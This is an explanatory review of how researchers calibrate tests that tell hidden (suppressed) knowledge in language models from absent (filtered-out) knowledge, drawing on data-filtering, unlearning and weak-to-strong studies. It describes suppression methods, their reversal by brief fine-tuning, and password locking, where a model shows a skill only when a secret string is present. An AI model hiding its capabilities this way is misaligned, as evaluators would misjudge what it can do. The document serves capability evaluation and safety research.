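# Never-Learned and Suppressed Models as Calibration Cases for Elicitation Tests

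## What an elicitation test has to tell apart

Extra training often makes a language model better at a subject, and this can happen in two ways. The training may bring out knowledge the model already had but didn't show, which researchers call elicitation, or it may supply knowledge the model lacked, which is teaching. An elicitation test is a procedure for judging which of the two happened. Researchers can check such a test by trying it on models for which they already know the answer, because the builders controlled what the models were trained on.

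A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Developers set the parameters in two stages. Pretraining runs through an enormous collection of text, the corpus, and adjusts the parameters at every step to make the actual next token more probable. Fine-tuning continues this process on a far smaller set of chosen examples, such as exam questions with their answers. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, and their longest fine-tuning runs used 300 million tokens.

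Accuracy and loss both measure how well a model does. Accuracy is the share of questions it gets right. If the model gives the right answer probability *p*, its loss on that question is −log₂ *p* bits. A model that has no knowledge of the subject of a four-option exam and spreads its probability evenly has an accuracy of about 25% and a loss of 2 bits per question. A model that puts 90% on the right option has a loss of about 0.15 bits.

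### Two models at chance

Suppose two models both score 25% on a four-option medical exam. The first is a never-learned model, whose builders removed medical text from the corpus before pretraining, a step called data filtering. The second is a suppressed model. Its builders pretrained it on the full corpus, including medicine, then trained it not to show what it had learned. One way to do this is unlearning, which is training after pretraining that aims to remove or disable knowledge of a subject. An unfiltered baseline, a model of the same size and training length that was trained on the full corpus and never suppressed, scores, say, 60%.

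The exam score can't separate the first two, because it only records which answers the model gave. Loss may not separate them either, since a suppressed model can spread its probability over the four options as evenly as a model that never learned the subject. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that elicitation and teaching can start from identical zero-shot performance, meaning performance without worked examples or extra training.

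So fine-tune both on medical questions and suppose that both climb to 60%. The scores still match. It is tempting to look at the size of the jump instead, on the thought that a leap from chance to competence must mean the knowledge was there all along (or, on the opposite thought, that so large a change must be new learning). Neither inference works. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, give a piece of mathematics that shows why a big gain can be pure elicitation. They consider reinforcement learning, in which a training process rewards good responses, with a penalty for straying from the starting model. The ideal result of such training is

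$$q(y \mid x) \;\propto\; p_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

where *p₀* is the probability that the starting model gave response *y* to prompt *x*, *q* is the probability after training, *R* is the reward, and *β* sets how heavy the penalty is. Suppose the starting model gives the correct response one time in a thousand and a wrong one otherwise. If the correct response earns a reward larger by 10*β*, training multiplies its odds by e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the correct response now appears about 96% of the time. The gain is enormous, yet training has only reweighted two responses that the model could already produce. Real training only approximates this formula, but the lesson about jumps survives that.

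The type of training also doesn't settle whether a model already had a behaviour. Li and Liu reject the common view that fine-tuning on demonstrations is imitation and reinforcement learning is discovery. Demonstrations from a stronger model can contain behaviour that the student would never have produced by itself, while reinforcement learning with a heavy penalty mostly amplifies what was there. They count a behaviour as already known if the model can produce it within a practical budget of attempts and computation, though others define "already knew" differently.

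### Who needs the distinction

Evaluators most obviously need this distinction, because they have to judge what a model could do for someone who tries harder than they did, and a score only sets a lower bound. *LLM Capability Limits* (2026) notes in passing that different ways of prompting, steering or fine-tuning a model bring out different fractions of its latent behaviour. Developers act on such judgements. In 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because the company "could not rule out" a dangerous capability (quoted by O'Brien and colleagues).

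Fine-tuning is the evaluator's strongest way of getting past a low score, but also the one most likely to contaminate the measurement. If a model's score rises to 60% after fine-tuning on ten thousand medical questions, the training may have brought out knowledge the model already had, or it may have taught the model something new. Donoway and colleagues explain that the difference matters for safety because someone with little data and computing power may be able to bring out a latent capability. A capability that has to be taught presents a higher and more predictable barrier, since the missing information must come from outside the model.

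Whether a model had a capability before fine-tuning matters more when training material is scarce or the person doing the fine-tuning doesn't have the answers. In those cases, an evaluator wants to measure what the model itself contributes. It matters less for a subject like medicine, where textbooks are everywhere and anybody might be able to fine-tune the model to competence.

Developers who say that unlearning has removed a subject are claiming that the model no longer has the knowledge, and a fall to chance-level scores is weak evidence for that. Jain and colleagues argued in 2023 that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities and typically adds a thin "wrapper" that further fine-tuning can quickly undo. O'Brien and colleagues report that several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer consistently undo existing tamper-resistance techniques. (A step is one adjustment of the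 parameters, made on one batch of examples.) These developers therefore want an elicitation test to show that fine-tuning taught the model the subject again, medicine for example, because that would mean the removal was real.

In a third group of experiments, elicitation is the whole purpose. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a study from OpenAI, wanted to know whether people could one day supervise systems more capable than themselves. As a stand-in for the human supervisor they used a small model. They fine-tuned it on correct answers, let it label new examples, mistakes included, and then fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. Finally they fine-tuned a copy of the large model on correct labels to get a ceiling. Their measure is the share of the gap that the weak labels recover:

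$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

If a supervisor has 60% accuracy, its student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap between supervisor and ceiling. "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" reports that GPT-4 typically recovered about half of this gap on language tasks when supervised by a model at the level of GPT-2, and nearly 80% with an added training term that favours confident predictions.

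"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" rests on the hope that the weak supervisor need not teach anything and only has to "elicit what the strong model already knows". But the paper warns of "pretraining leakage", meaning that the strong models had probably met many of the tasks in pretraining, at least indirectly. Simple science questions like those in SciQ, one of its test sets, were very likely somewhere in the corpus. A future system's superhuman knowledge might never have appeared in any text, and might be harder to elicit. The paper says this difference "could cause our results to be overly optimistic".

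Their own data give some reason to take the worry seriously. For the largest models, a prompt with five worked examples did about as well as fine-tuning on many of the tasks, and five examples are too few to teach much science. A small image experiment provides evidence on the other side. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, supervised models that DINO had pretrained on unlabeled pictures, and these models became much more accurate than AlexNet. So a model can outperform its supervisor without having seen the labels in pretraining. But these models had seen a great many pictures, so they are a poor match for a model that never met the subject.

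*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also supports this, using a simplified mathematical model of weak-to-strong training. Earlier results had shown that learning in this model fails from a random start. The paper proves that the student can surpass its supervisor when pretraining has already placed it close enough to the solution. The student then improves until it levels off at a limit set by the supervisor's bias. If something like this holds for real language models, a weak-to-strong result is hard to interpret without knowing what the strong model had already learned. Burns and colleagues' ceiling doesn't show this, because fine-tuning on correct labels may itself have taught the model something. A strong model pretrained without science questions would make a cleaner control.

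### Calibration, and the two ways to be wrong

A calibration case for an elicitation test is a model whose correct verdict researchers take as known, which is "hidden" for a suppressed model and "absent" for a never-learned one. Researchers use these cases to measure how often the test misses hidden knowledge and how often it falsely detects it. Hospitals can check a new blood test in the same way, by trying it on people whose condition they have established by other means, such as a biopsy.

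| True status of the model | Verdict: the knowledge was hidden, fine-tuning elicited it | Verdict: the knowledge was absent, fine-tuning taught it |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressed model (learned the subject, then trained not to show it) | Correct | False negative |
| Never-learned model (subject filtered out before pretraining) | False positive | Correct |

In an elicitation test, a false positive is a verdict that a model was hiding knowledge it never had, and a false negative is a verdict that a model lacked knowledge it was hiding.

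Calibrating an elicitation test requires both suppressed and never-learned models. A test that returns "hidden" for every model whose score goes up would be right about every suppressed model, so trying it only on those would not reveal that it is useless. A more plausible test returns "hidden" whenever a model reaches the baseline's score within a fixed number of fine-tuning tokens. Suppressed models can be used to check whether that limit is high enough to catch them, but only never-learned models can be used to check whether it also catches quick learners with no hidden knowledge.

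A report should also give the two error rates separately, because a single figure for "percent correct" depends on the mix of cases. Suppose a test flags 90% of suppressed models and wrongly flags 30% of never-learned ones. In a trial with twenty of each, it flags 18 suppressed models and 6 never-learned ones, so three-quarters of its flags are right. In a group of a hundred models of which only ten hide knowledge, it flags 9 of the ten and 27 of the other ninety, so only a quarter of its flags are right. The test's error rates are the same in both groups, but hidden knowledge is rarer in the second, and nobody knows how common it is among models in actual use.

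Which error is worse depends on what the test is for. A false negative leads an evaluator to pass a model that hides a capability. A false positive makes it look as if a developer who removed a subject had only suppressed it. In weak-to-strong work, a false positive would lead researchers to credit a method with drawing out knowledge that the labels had taught.

The comparison with medicine is imperfect because a biopsy examines the patient's tissue, while the label on a calibration case comes from the model's training history. That label can be wrong, since filters let some documents through and training meant to hide a subject might erase part of it. When a test disagrees with the label, the test is therefore not necessarily wrong.

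### Where the idea of relearning comes from

One of the oldest ideas for telling the two models apart is to time them: whatever relearns fast probably never lost the thing. It began with people. The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, in *Memory*, a monograph of 1885, learned lists of nonsense syllables by heart and learned them again after intervals of up to 31 days. Much of what he had learned no longer came back unaided, but he reasoned that "hidden but yet existent dispositions" remained. The work of relearning, compared with the work needed when no such traces exist, would measure them. His formula for the savings is

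$$Q = \frac{100\,D}{L-85}$$

where *L* is the time in seconds that he first needed for a set of eight lists, *D* is how much less time he needed the second time, and 85 seconds is his estimate for reciting the lists, which he did not count as learning. If the first learning took 1,085 seconds and the relearning 748, *D* is 337 and the savings are 33.7%, which happens to be his average after 24 hours. After 19 minutes it was 58%, and after a month about a fifth. Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve*, repeated the experiment, with Dros as the only subject, and got a similar curve. They also note that psychologists had largely dropped the method because they found it less reliable than other measures of memory, though *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure* (2023) offers a proof that savings do not depend on how strongly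 a person encoded the material at first. For language models the awkward part is *L*. Ebbinghaus had timed his own first learning, whereas a language model picks up medicine somewhere in the middle of pretraining, mixed with everything else, and nobody has a clock on it. A never-learned model can fill the gap: the fine-tuning it needs to learn the subject from nothing stands in for the first learning.

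A century after Ebbinghaus, Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski described the effect in an artificial network in "Learning and Relearning in Boltzmann Machines", a chapter of Rumelhart and colleagues' *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986). They trained a small network to connect written words with their meanings, then disturbed its connections so that it made many errors. When they retrained it, it recovered much faster than it had first learned from a comparable level of performance. When they left a few words out of the retraining, the network got better at those words too. Each connection held some information about every word, so repairing the connections for some words did much to repair them for the rest. A model that had never learned the left-out words would have no reason to improve on them, so this second finding is stronger evidence of hidden knowledge than speed alone. However,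 Hinton and Sejnowski's damage affected all the words alike, while unlearning targets one subject and tries to spare the others, so it may leave a different kind of trace.

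## Building the two reference models

Suppressed models are cheap to make because anyone with a trained model can suppress its knowledge of a subject with some extra fine-tuning. In one experiment on medicine, a thousand steps were more than enough. A never-learned model needs a separate pretraining run on a corpus without the subject. O'Brien and colleagues did all the pretraining for *Deep Ignorance* under a $476,000 computing contract, and a single run used 128 graphics processors for about five days. Such costs have kept most academic and non-profit researchers from pretraining models, so never-learned models are scarce.

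### Filtering out whole documents

O'Brien and colleagues wanted a model that lacked the knowledge tested by WMDP-Bio, an exam of four-option biology questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge but are not dangerous themselves. They built their filter from the scientific papers that come with the exam, 24,453 on the same topics and 66,360 on general biology.

O'Brien and colleagues filter the corpus in two stages. The first is a keyword blocklist. To build it, they had Llama 3.3 70B extract technical terms from 15,231 of the on-topic papers and check that each term pointed to the subject by itself. They kept a term only if on-topic papers accounted for at least 40% of its appearances, which left 6,178 terms. More than 90% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and stay in the corpus without further review. The rest go to a classifier, a small language model fine-tuned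 on 198,184 labelled documents to estimate the probability that a text is on the subject. If the subject were medicine, a travel blog that mentions an insulin pump would pass the first stage. A page that mentions both insulin pumps and ketoacidosis would go to the classifier, which might still keep it if it were a diabetic's account of running a marathon. The pipeline adds 0.83% to the computation of a training run.

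For most of the corpus, though, they skipped the classifier. They pretrained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by an "annealing" phase of 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and question-and-answer text. Both of their main filters use only the blocklist on the web text, removing any document with two listed terms, 8.42% of the total. The strong filter does the same to the annealing text and removes 9.36% of its documents. The weak filter also uses the classifier on the annealing text and removes only 4.96%. It replaces the removed documents with ones that the blocklist flagged but the classifier passed, which keeps the amount of science about the same.

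In their own plain-language account O'Brien and colleagues stress that every setting of the models is identical except the data. A filtered corpus is smaller, so the filtered models went over part of the text a second time to reach the same number of tokens. The models then had these scores, in per cent, before anyone fine-tuned them:

| Model | Exam, options shown | Exam, options hidden | Average of four general tests |
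|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered baseline | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |

Chance is 25% in both exam columns. On the original exam, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, and three other language models got more than half the questions right from the options alone. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the 405 questions that all three models could guess this way, and the first column uses the 868 that remained. For the second column, they gave the model only the question, computed how probable it made each of the four answers (with a correction for length), and counted the most probable one as its choice. They left out questions that make no sense without the options.

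The filtered models score at or very near chance with the options hidden, but nine or ten points above chance with the options shown. It isn't obvious why. Some test-taking tricks may have survived the clean-up. A model that knows ordinary biology could also rule out an implausible option without knowing the subject, but only when it can see the options. Either way, the second column suggests that little of the gain comes from knowledge of the subject itself.

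### Filtering out single tokens

A document filter has to keep or discard each document whole, although many documents that touch on the filtered subject are mostly about something else. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, measured this problem for medicine. Only about 23% of the documents in their corpus had no medical tokens. Their document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Document filtering therefore discards a lot of harmless text and still leaves medical fragments throughout the corpus. Models can learn from such fragments. GPT-2 picked up some basic French from English documents that contained occasional French sentences.

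Filtering tokens requires a label for each one. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. The autoencoder breaks the model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. They used another model to pick out the medical features and kept 600. They labelled a token medical if at least two of these features were far above their usual level, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens on which at least one was active, so that the whole phrase "insert the catheter" gets the label and not just "catheter". Running this procedure over an entire corpus would take too much compute, so they ran it on a sample and trained a small classifier to reproduce the labels. The classifier's labels differ from the originals on about 11% of tokens.

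They then tried two ways of using the labels, loss masking and removal. In the sentence "The nurse gave him warfarin, and he went home in the morning," loss masking keeps "warfarin" as context for predicting "home" but doesn't train the model to predict "warfarin" itself. Removal also replaces the word with a meaningless placeholder, so it never appears in the model's input. Masking keeps the sentence readable, but the model may learn something about what warfarin is from the surrounding words. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

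Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and expressed the effect as a compute slowdown. Suppose a model pretrained on filtered text with an amount of computation *C_f* ends up with a certain loss on medical articles. They trained a series of unfiltered models too, and from the curve of loss against computation they read off *C_b*, the computation at which an unfiltered model has the same loss. Then

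$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C_f}{C_b}$$

For the largest models, the slowdown is about 30 for document filtering and over 7,000 for token removal (Rathi and Radford's appendix gives the inverse ratio). These slowdowns can be converted into equivalent model sizes because, in the standard recipe that Rathi and Radford follow, training tokens grow in proportion to parameters, so computation grows with the square of the parameter count. A slowdown of 30 means that the 1.8-billion-parameter model is about as bad at medical text as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters, and a slowdown of 7,000 makes it comparable to one with about 22 million. That is well below the smallest model in their range, so the larger slowdown figure probably depends on extending the baseline curve past its measured end, and "in the thousands" is a safer reading than the exact number.

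The slowdown also doesn't directly measure how hard fine-tuning would be, because it compares pretraining runs. A model with a slowdown of 7,000 might later learn medicine with far less than a 7,000-fold increase in any resource.

Rathi and Radford point out that loss on medical text is also a slightly unfair measure of masking, because masking acts directly on that loss. They therefore tested the 1.8-billion-parameter models on two medical licensing and entrance exams and on health questions that people commonly search for. The filtered models scored around chance on the exams. Another language model graded the answers to the health questions, and the models with token filtering were about ten times less correct than the baseline. The token-filtered models' scores on non-medical subjects barely changed.

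### What a never-learned model has learned anyway

One of the health questions was how to treat an arterial thrombus, a blood clot in an artery. The baseline explained what a clot is and suggested blood-thinning drugs or surgery. The model with document filtering correctly recommended anticoagulants, but also physical therapy, which is irrelevant. The model with loss masking described a thrombus as an infection of the heart and liver. These are single sampled answers, but they fit the overall scores, where document filtering did less damage than loss masking. The model with document filtering is hard to label "absent" because it still recommended a correct treatment.

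Some of this knowledge comes from text that got through the filter. O'Brien and colleagues report that their blocklist catches 98% of on-subject documents (its recall), but that only 44% of the documents it catches are on-subject (its precision). If both figures held across the corpus, roughly 280,000 on-subject documents would have stayed in it. The recall figure also doesn't show how many ordinary web pages on the subject the blocklist misses, because the evaluation set included only web pages that the blocklist had already flagged. All the misses came from scientific papers and rewritten versions of papers, which are the kind of text that supplied the blocklist's keywords.

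A filter can lose much of its effect by missing a small amount of data. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried to keep a 64-million-parameter model from learning Spanish while it trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They controlled how much Spanish their filter missed, and the model's loss on Spanish fell quickly once even a few Spanish stories got through. Rathi and Radford found much the same when they randomly flipped some of their classifier's labels. When the error rate was low, a slight increase weakened the filter sharply, and further increases made less and less difference.

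Their remedy is to set the filter's threshold low and remove anything remotely suspicious. The filtered model then needs more pretraining to recover its general ability, but it ends up with little knowledge of the subject. When they started filtering 40% of the way through pretraining, the effect was about ten times weaker.

The other source of partial knowledge is text that the builders kept on purpose. Rathi and Radford count symptoms, treatments, physiology and disease as medicine, but not public health, psychiatry, pregnancy or non-medical biochemistry, so a model that never learned medicine by their definition has still read about epidemics and childbirth. Wherever the line is drawn, the texts on either side share vocabulary. For the WMDP collections, *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) cites a measured overlap between the on-subject and the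 general biology papers of 20.8% of single words and 5.5% of word pairs. A model can also build a skill from pieces of knowledge that each look harmless, a difficulty that *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) raises about removing knowledge in general. For example, a model that is good at physiology and chemistry may work out what a drug does without having read about it.

A filtered model can recognise the subject that was filtered out of its training data. Rathi and Radford trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity to tell medical from non-medical tokens, and the filtered models did only slightly worse than the baseline. The filtered models were much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suspect that the filtered model separates familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones, which takes no medical knowledge. An elicitation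 test that checks for an internal signal that a token is medical would find one in both kinds of model.

### What each method of suppression changes

Refusal training changes the model the least. The builder fine-tunes the model on questions about the subject with a refusal as the answer, usually mixed with ordinary requests and answers so that it doesn't start refusing everything. Nothing in those examples contradicts a medical fact, so the model's predictions on medical articles should hardly change. Rathi and Radford trained their chat models this way, including those trained on filtered data, using one-sentence refusals to health questions. The model trained with token removal refused new health questions at twice the rate of the baseline. A refusal is therefore no sign that the model has the knowledge to answer.

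Ordinary training lowers −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the actual text. Gradient ascent instead lowers log *p* on text about the subject, so correct medical sentences become less and less probable. But log *p* has no floor. When *p* drops from 0.1 to 0.001, the loss falls from −2.3 to −6.9, and it can keep falling indefinitely while the model's other abilities deteriorate. Builders therefore add a retain loss, which penalises drift from the original model on other text. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) sets out two common versions of this loss. It also describes a preference-training variant, in which the model learns to prefer answers such as "I Don't Know" to the correct text. This partly combines refusal and gradient ascent.

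Negative preference optimisation (NPO) keeps the second half of that variant and drops the preferred answer. With *p₀* for the probability under the original model, its loss is

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{p}{p_0}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

Unlike the gradient ascent loss, the NPO loss has a floor, at zero. With *β* = 1, NPO at first pushes a sentence's probability down as strongly as gradient ascent does. Once that probability has fallen to a hundredth of its original value, the push has faded to about 2% of its initial strength. This explains the finding reported in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* (2025) that NPO is less prone to run out of control.

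Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, leaves the output alone and goes for the activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) draws this contrast with NPO. RMU's loss has two parts:

$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{forget}}\,\lVert h(x) - c\,u \rVert^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{retain}}\,\lVert h(x) - h_0(x) \rVert^2$$

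Here *h*(*x*) is the activation at one chosen layer for a token of text *x*, and *h₀*(*x*) is the original model's activation at the same layer. The vector *u* is a random direction, drawn once and then fixed, *c* sets how far along it the target lies, and *α* sets the weight of the second term. The first term pushes the activations for every token of medical text toward the same arbitrary point, and the second keeps the activations for all other text where they were in the original model.

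Suppose the layer had only two numbers per token instead of thousands, with *u* = (0.6, 0.8) and *c* = 20, so the target is (12, 16). A token from an article on kidneys sits at (3, 4) and contributes 81 + 144 = 225 to the loss. A token from an article on hearts sits at (5, −2) and contributes 49 + 324 = 373. Training moves both towards (12, 16), and the closer they get, the less information the later layers have to distinguish kidneys from hearts. Choosing *c* takes care because activations differ in length from model to model. According to *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), a variant called Adaptive RMU scales the target to the length of the original activation. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) explains that *u* fixes the direction of the shift before unlearning starts, while *c* sets only its size.

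Rathi and Radford measured the RMU loss at the middle layer of their models and adjusted only that layer and the two before it. They used medical papers as the forget text and Project Gutenberg books as the retain text. Since the layers above the middle did not change, whatever they contributed to answering medical questions is presumably still in place but receives scrambled input. This is a good reason to expect an RMU model to be a suppressed model in the full sense.

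Circuit breaking also acts on activations, but without a random target. Its forget loss turns the activations on the subject until they are at right angles to those of the original model, so later layers can no longer read anything off in the old direction. Its retain loss again holds the activations on other text in place. O'Brien and colleagues applied it at six layers of their models. They trained only low-rank adapters, small sets of parameters added on top of the existing ones, so everything the model learned in pretraining is still there underneath. In a second version they added latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's activations to bring the unwanted answers back and trains the model to resist the disturbance.

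Password locking is the only one of these methods that gives the builder a way to bring the skill back on request. The builder fine-tunes the model on two sets of examples. In one, every prompt contains a secret string and the answers are as good as the model can make them. In the other, the prompts lack the string and the answers are wrong or come from a much weaker model. The resulting model answers medical questions well only when the prompt contains the password. The skill has to survive fine-tuning because half the training examples require it, which makes password locking a good starting point for anyone who wants a calibration case whose label is beyond doubt. But a password-locked model resembles a model that hides something deliberately more than one that has been through unlearning, so a test might do well on the first and poorly on the second.

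### Was the knowledge there to begin with?

The obvious check is to score the model before suppression, on the same exam and in the same format. Some of the circuit-breaking models in *Deep Ignorance* pass this check because O'Brien and colleagues made them from the unfiltered baseline, which scored 43% and 36%.

A model that knew the answer to a fraction *k* of the questions and guessed the rest would score *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so a score of 43% gives *k* = 0.24. The baseline therefore knew roughly a quarter of the exam, and suppression can hide no more than that in a copy of it. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately stopped at this level to save their computing budget for more filtering experiments. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a somewhat larger open model, scores 65% on the same questions, which means it knows just over half of the answers by the same formula. A suppressed version of that model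 would contain more knowledge for an elicitation test to find, but nobody has a filtered version to compare it with.

Rathi and Radford found that their models with fewer than 1.8 billion parameters were too weak on medical exams to show any difference between filtered and unfiltered training. Suppressing medicine in one of those small models could not lower its exam score, but it could still raise its loss on medical articles. The check therefore has to use the same measure as the later elicitation test.

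A good score before suppression shows that the model once had the knowledge, but not that the knowledge survived. The builder of a password-locked model can check this by entering the password. For other methods, the builder could fine-tune the model briefly and see whether the score jumps back, as it does after circuit breaking. But a label confirmed this way can't be used to check a test that relies on relearning speed, because the label and the test would depend on the same evidence. Checking such a test would require other evidence that the knowledge survived, such as the fact that adapters leave the original parameters unchanged.

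### Matching the pair

Suppose a suppressed model and a never-learned model behave differently under an elicitation test. That counts for the test only if the difference comes from the hidden knowledge, so everything else should be equal. The published figures show how close builders get:

| What should be equal | Published figures | Equal? |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | One design with 6.9 billion parameters for every *Deep Ignorance* model | Yes |
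| Pretraining tokens | 550 billion each in *Deep Ignorance*; far fewer for the filtered model in the Spanish experiment | It depends |
| General ability | Average of four tests: 56.1 (baseline), 55.5 (strong filter), 57.9 (weak filter) | Roughly |
| Familiarity with the answer format | Gain from extra multiple-choice practice: 2.1 points (baseline), 2.0 points (weak filter) | Yes |
| Starting score on the subject | Loss on medical text: 10.7 (RMU), about 3.6 (token removal) | No |

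Filtering can easily leave the two models trained on different numbers of tokens. In the Spanish experiment, Shilov and colleagues dropped the Spanish stories and trained the filtered model for one pass over the remaining text. Because the Spanish stories were translations of the English ones, the filtered model with perfect labels saw only about half of the original text. Any difference between it and the baseline is then partly due to shorter training. O'Brien and colleagues avoided this problem by repeating text, with the minor drawback that the filtered model sees some documents twice.

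The models differ more on some individual tests than they do in average general ability. On LAMBADA, where the model must supply the last word of a passage, the baseline scores 47.1% and the weak-filter model 54.1%. The builders had replaced part of the filtered model's annealing text, and the replacement may have helped it on this test. A model that follows passages better might also learn a new subject faster from fine-tuning, which would make a never-learned model look like a suppressed one.

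A filter that removes science pages might also remove exam-style questions, and the filtered model could then fail because it lacks practice with the format. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned both models on 98,764 multiple-choice questions from other subjects, with the blocklist applied to those questions too. The baseline's score on the biology exam rose from 43.6% to 45.6%, and the weak-filter model's rose from 33.9% to 35.8%. Because the gap barely changed, they concluded that the filtered model didn't know the answers.

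The starting score is the hard one to match. RMU left Rathi and Radford's model with a loss of 10.73 on medical text, about three times the loss of the model with token removal. If the loss is in natural logarithms, as is usual, the RMU model gives the correct next token a probability of about one in 46,000 on average, while the other gives it about one in 36. Spreading the probability evenly over the vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens would give a loss of 11.5. The RMU model has therefore lost almost all ability to predict medical text, including its ordinary English grammar. A model that had merely never learned medicine would not have a loss that high, so anyone could tell the two apart without fine-tuning.

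Part of such a loss can be superficial. If a model assigns almost no probability to certain words, its loss rises sharply on any text containing them, regardless of what else it has learned. Shilov and colleagues encountered this problem in their Spanish experiment, so they fitted a simple correction to each token's score before comparing losses. The same correction would make an RMU model and a filtered model easier to compare.

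In *Deep Ignorance*, circuit breaking lowers exam scores more than filtering does when the answer options are shown, but filtering lowers them more when the options are hidden. A suppressed model and a never-learned model that match on one format therefore differ on the other. A builder could stop the suppression early, when the suppressed model's score meets the never-learned model's, but would first have to choose which format to match.

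Two models with the same score can still differ in how well they use text in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of scientific papers and asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models scored near chance without the abstract but close to the baseline with it, since their training had not harmed their ability to read. The models that had been through both filtering and circuit breaking failed even when given the abstract, which contained the answer. An elicitation test that puts worked examples or background text into the prompt could therefore separate the pair for a reason unrelated to stored knowledge. The never-learned model would improve and the suppressed model would not, which is the opposite of what the test should show.

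Those doubly treated models are the best control available, although O'Brien and colleagues made them to test whether the effects of the two safeguards add up. A filtered model with circuit breaking has the scrambled activations of a suppressed model but lacks the knowledge. If a test returns "hidden" for it, the test is detecting signs of suppression rather than knowledge. The 18 models that O'Brien and colleagues released include four of this kind, two with the latent adversarial training and two without, as well as circuit-broken versions of the unfiltered baseline.

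### Cases in between

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov and colleagues use selective gradient masking, which belongs to neither kind. Before training, they reserve a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. In the Spanish experiment, this was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 hidden units in every layer (attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and hidden units process it further). Clearly Spanish text changes only the reserved parameters. Clearly English text runs through the network with the reserved parameters set to zero, so the rest of the network must learn to work without them. Text not sorted into either group trains the whole network normally. After training, they permanently set the reserved parameters to zero, which removes the model's Spanish.

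The method's advantage over filtering comes from the unsorted pile. A Spanish story that the classifier missed would teach a filtered model some Spanish. Here it mostly updates the reserved parameters, apparently because those already handle Spanish, so a missed story does less harm. Shilov and colleagues found that the leak into the rest of the network shrinks as models grow from 8 to 64 million parameters. They then applied the method to biology in a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. At any given level of general ability, this model was worse at biology than models trained with data filtering, but it needed about 6% more computation to learn everything else. Far larger models might behave differently, and nobody has published a test of the method on one.

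A model that learned biology in pretraining and then had the parameters holding that knowledge deleted is hard to label. Its history puts it with the suppressed models, but its present contents put it with the never-learned ones. When Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned such a model on biology, it behaved much more like a filtered model than like an RMU one. History and contents agree in the two reference models, and calibration depends on that agreement. When they differ, an evaluator cares about the contents, but the builder can vouch only for the history.

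Other models are harder to classify as never-learned or suppressed. Rathi and Radford's late-filtered models were trained on medical text for the first 40% of pretraining and none afterward, and only a test could show how much they retained. O'Brien and colleagues also trained two filtered models on false biology. They had a language model rewrite papers on the filtered subject with errors, subtle in one version and glaring in the other, and mixed the results into the annealing text. They expected this to lower the exam scores further, but the scores often rose. Since false papers can't teach true facts, O'Brien and colleagues suspect that exposure to biology-like text was enough to help the model exploit shortcuts in the questions. A tester who saw only the rise might mistake it for hidden knowledge coming out or for successful teaching.

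## How fast each kind of model relearns

The obvious way to compare a suppressed model with a never-learned one is to fine-tune both on the missing subject and see which catches up first. If the suppressed model still holds what it learned in pretraining, it should need less text. Measuring this requires several choices, though, and some of them can change the result as much as a real difference between the models would.

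### The procedure

The experimenter first picks a target level, the score at which a model counts as having relearned the subject. This is usually the score of the unfiltered baseline, a model of the same size that learned the subject in the ordinary way. The score can be accuracy on an exam or loss on articles, as long as the fine-tuning text doesn't include the exam or the articles. Otherwise a model could reach the target by memorising them.

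Then the experimenter tunes the learning rate, a number that sets how far each training step moves the parameters. A model learns slowly if the rate is too low, and if it is too high the model overshoots the target and may lose abilities it already had. Different models do best at different rates, so the fair procedure is to try several on each model and keep the one that gets that model to the target in the fewest tokens. If the experimenter instead tunes the rate on the suppressed model and uses it for both, the never-learned model may be slow only because the rate suits it badly. That slowness would look like evidence of hidden medical knowledge in the suppressed model.

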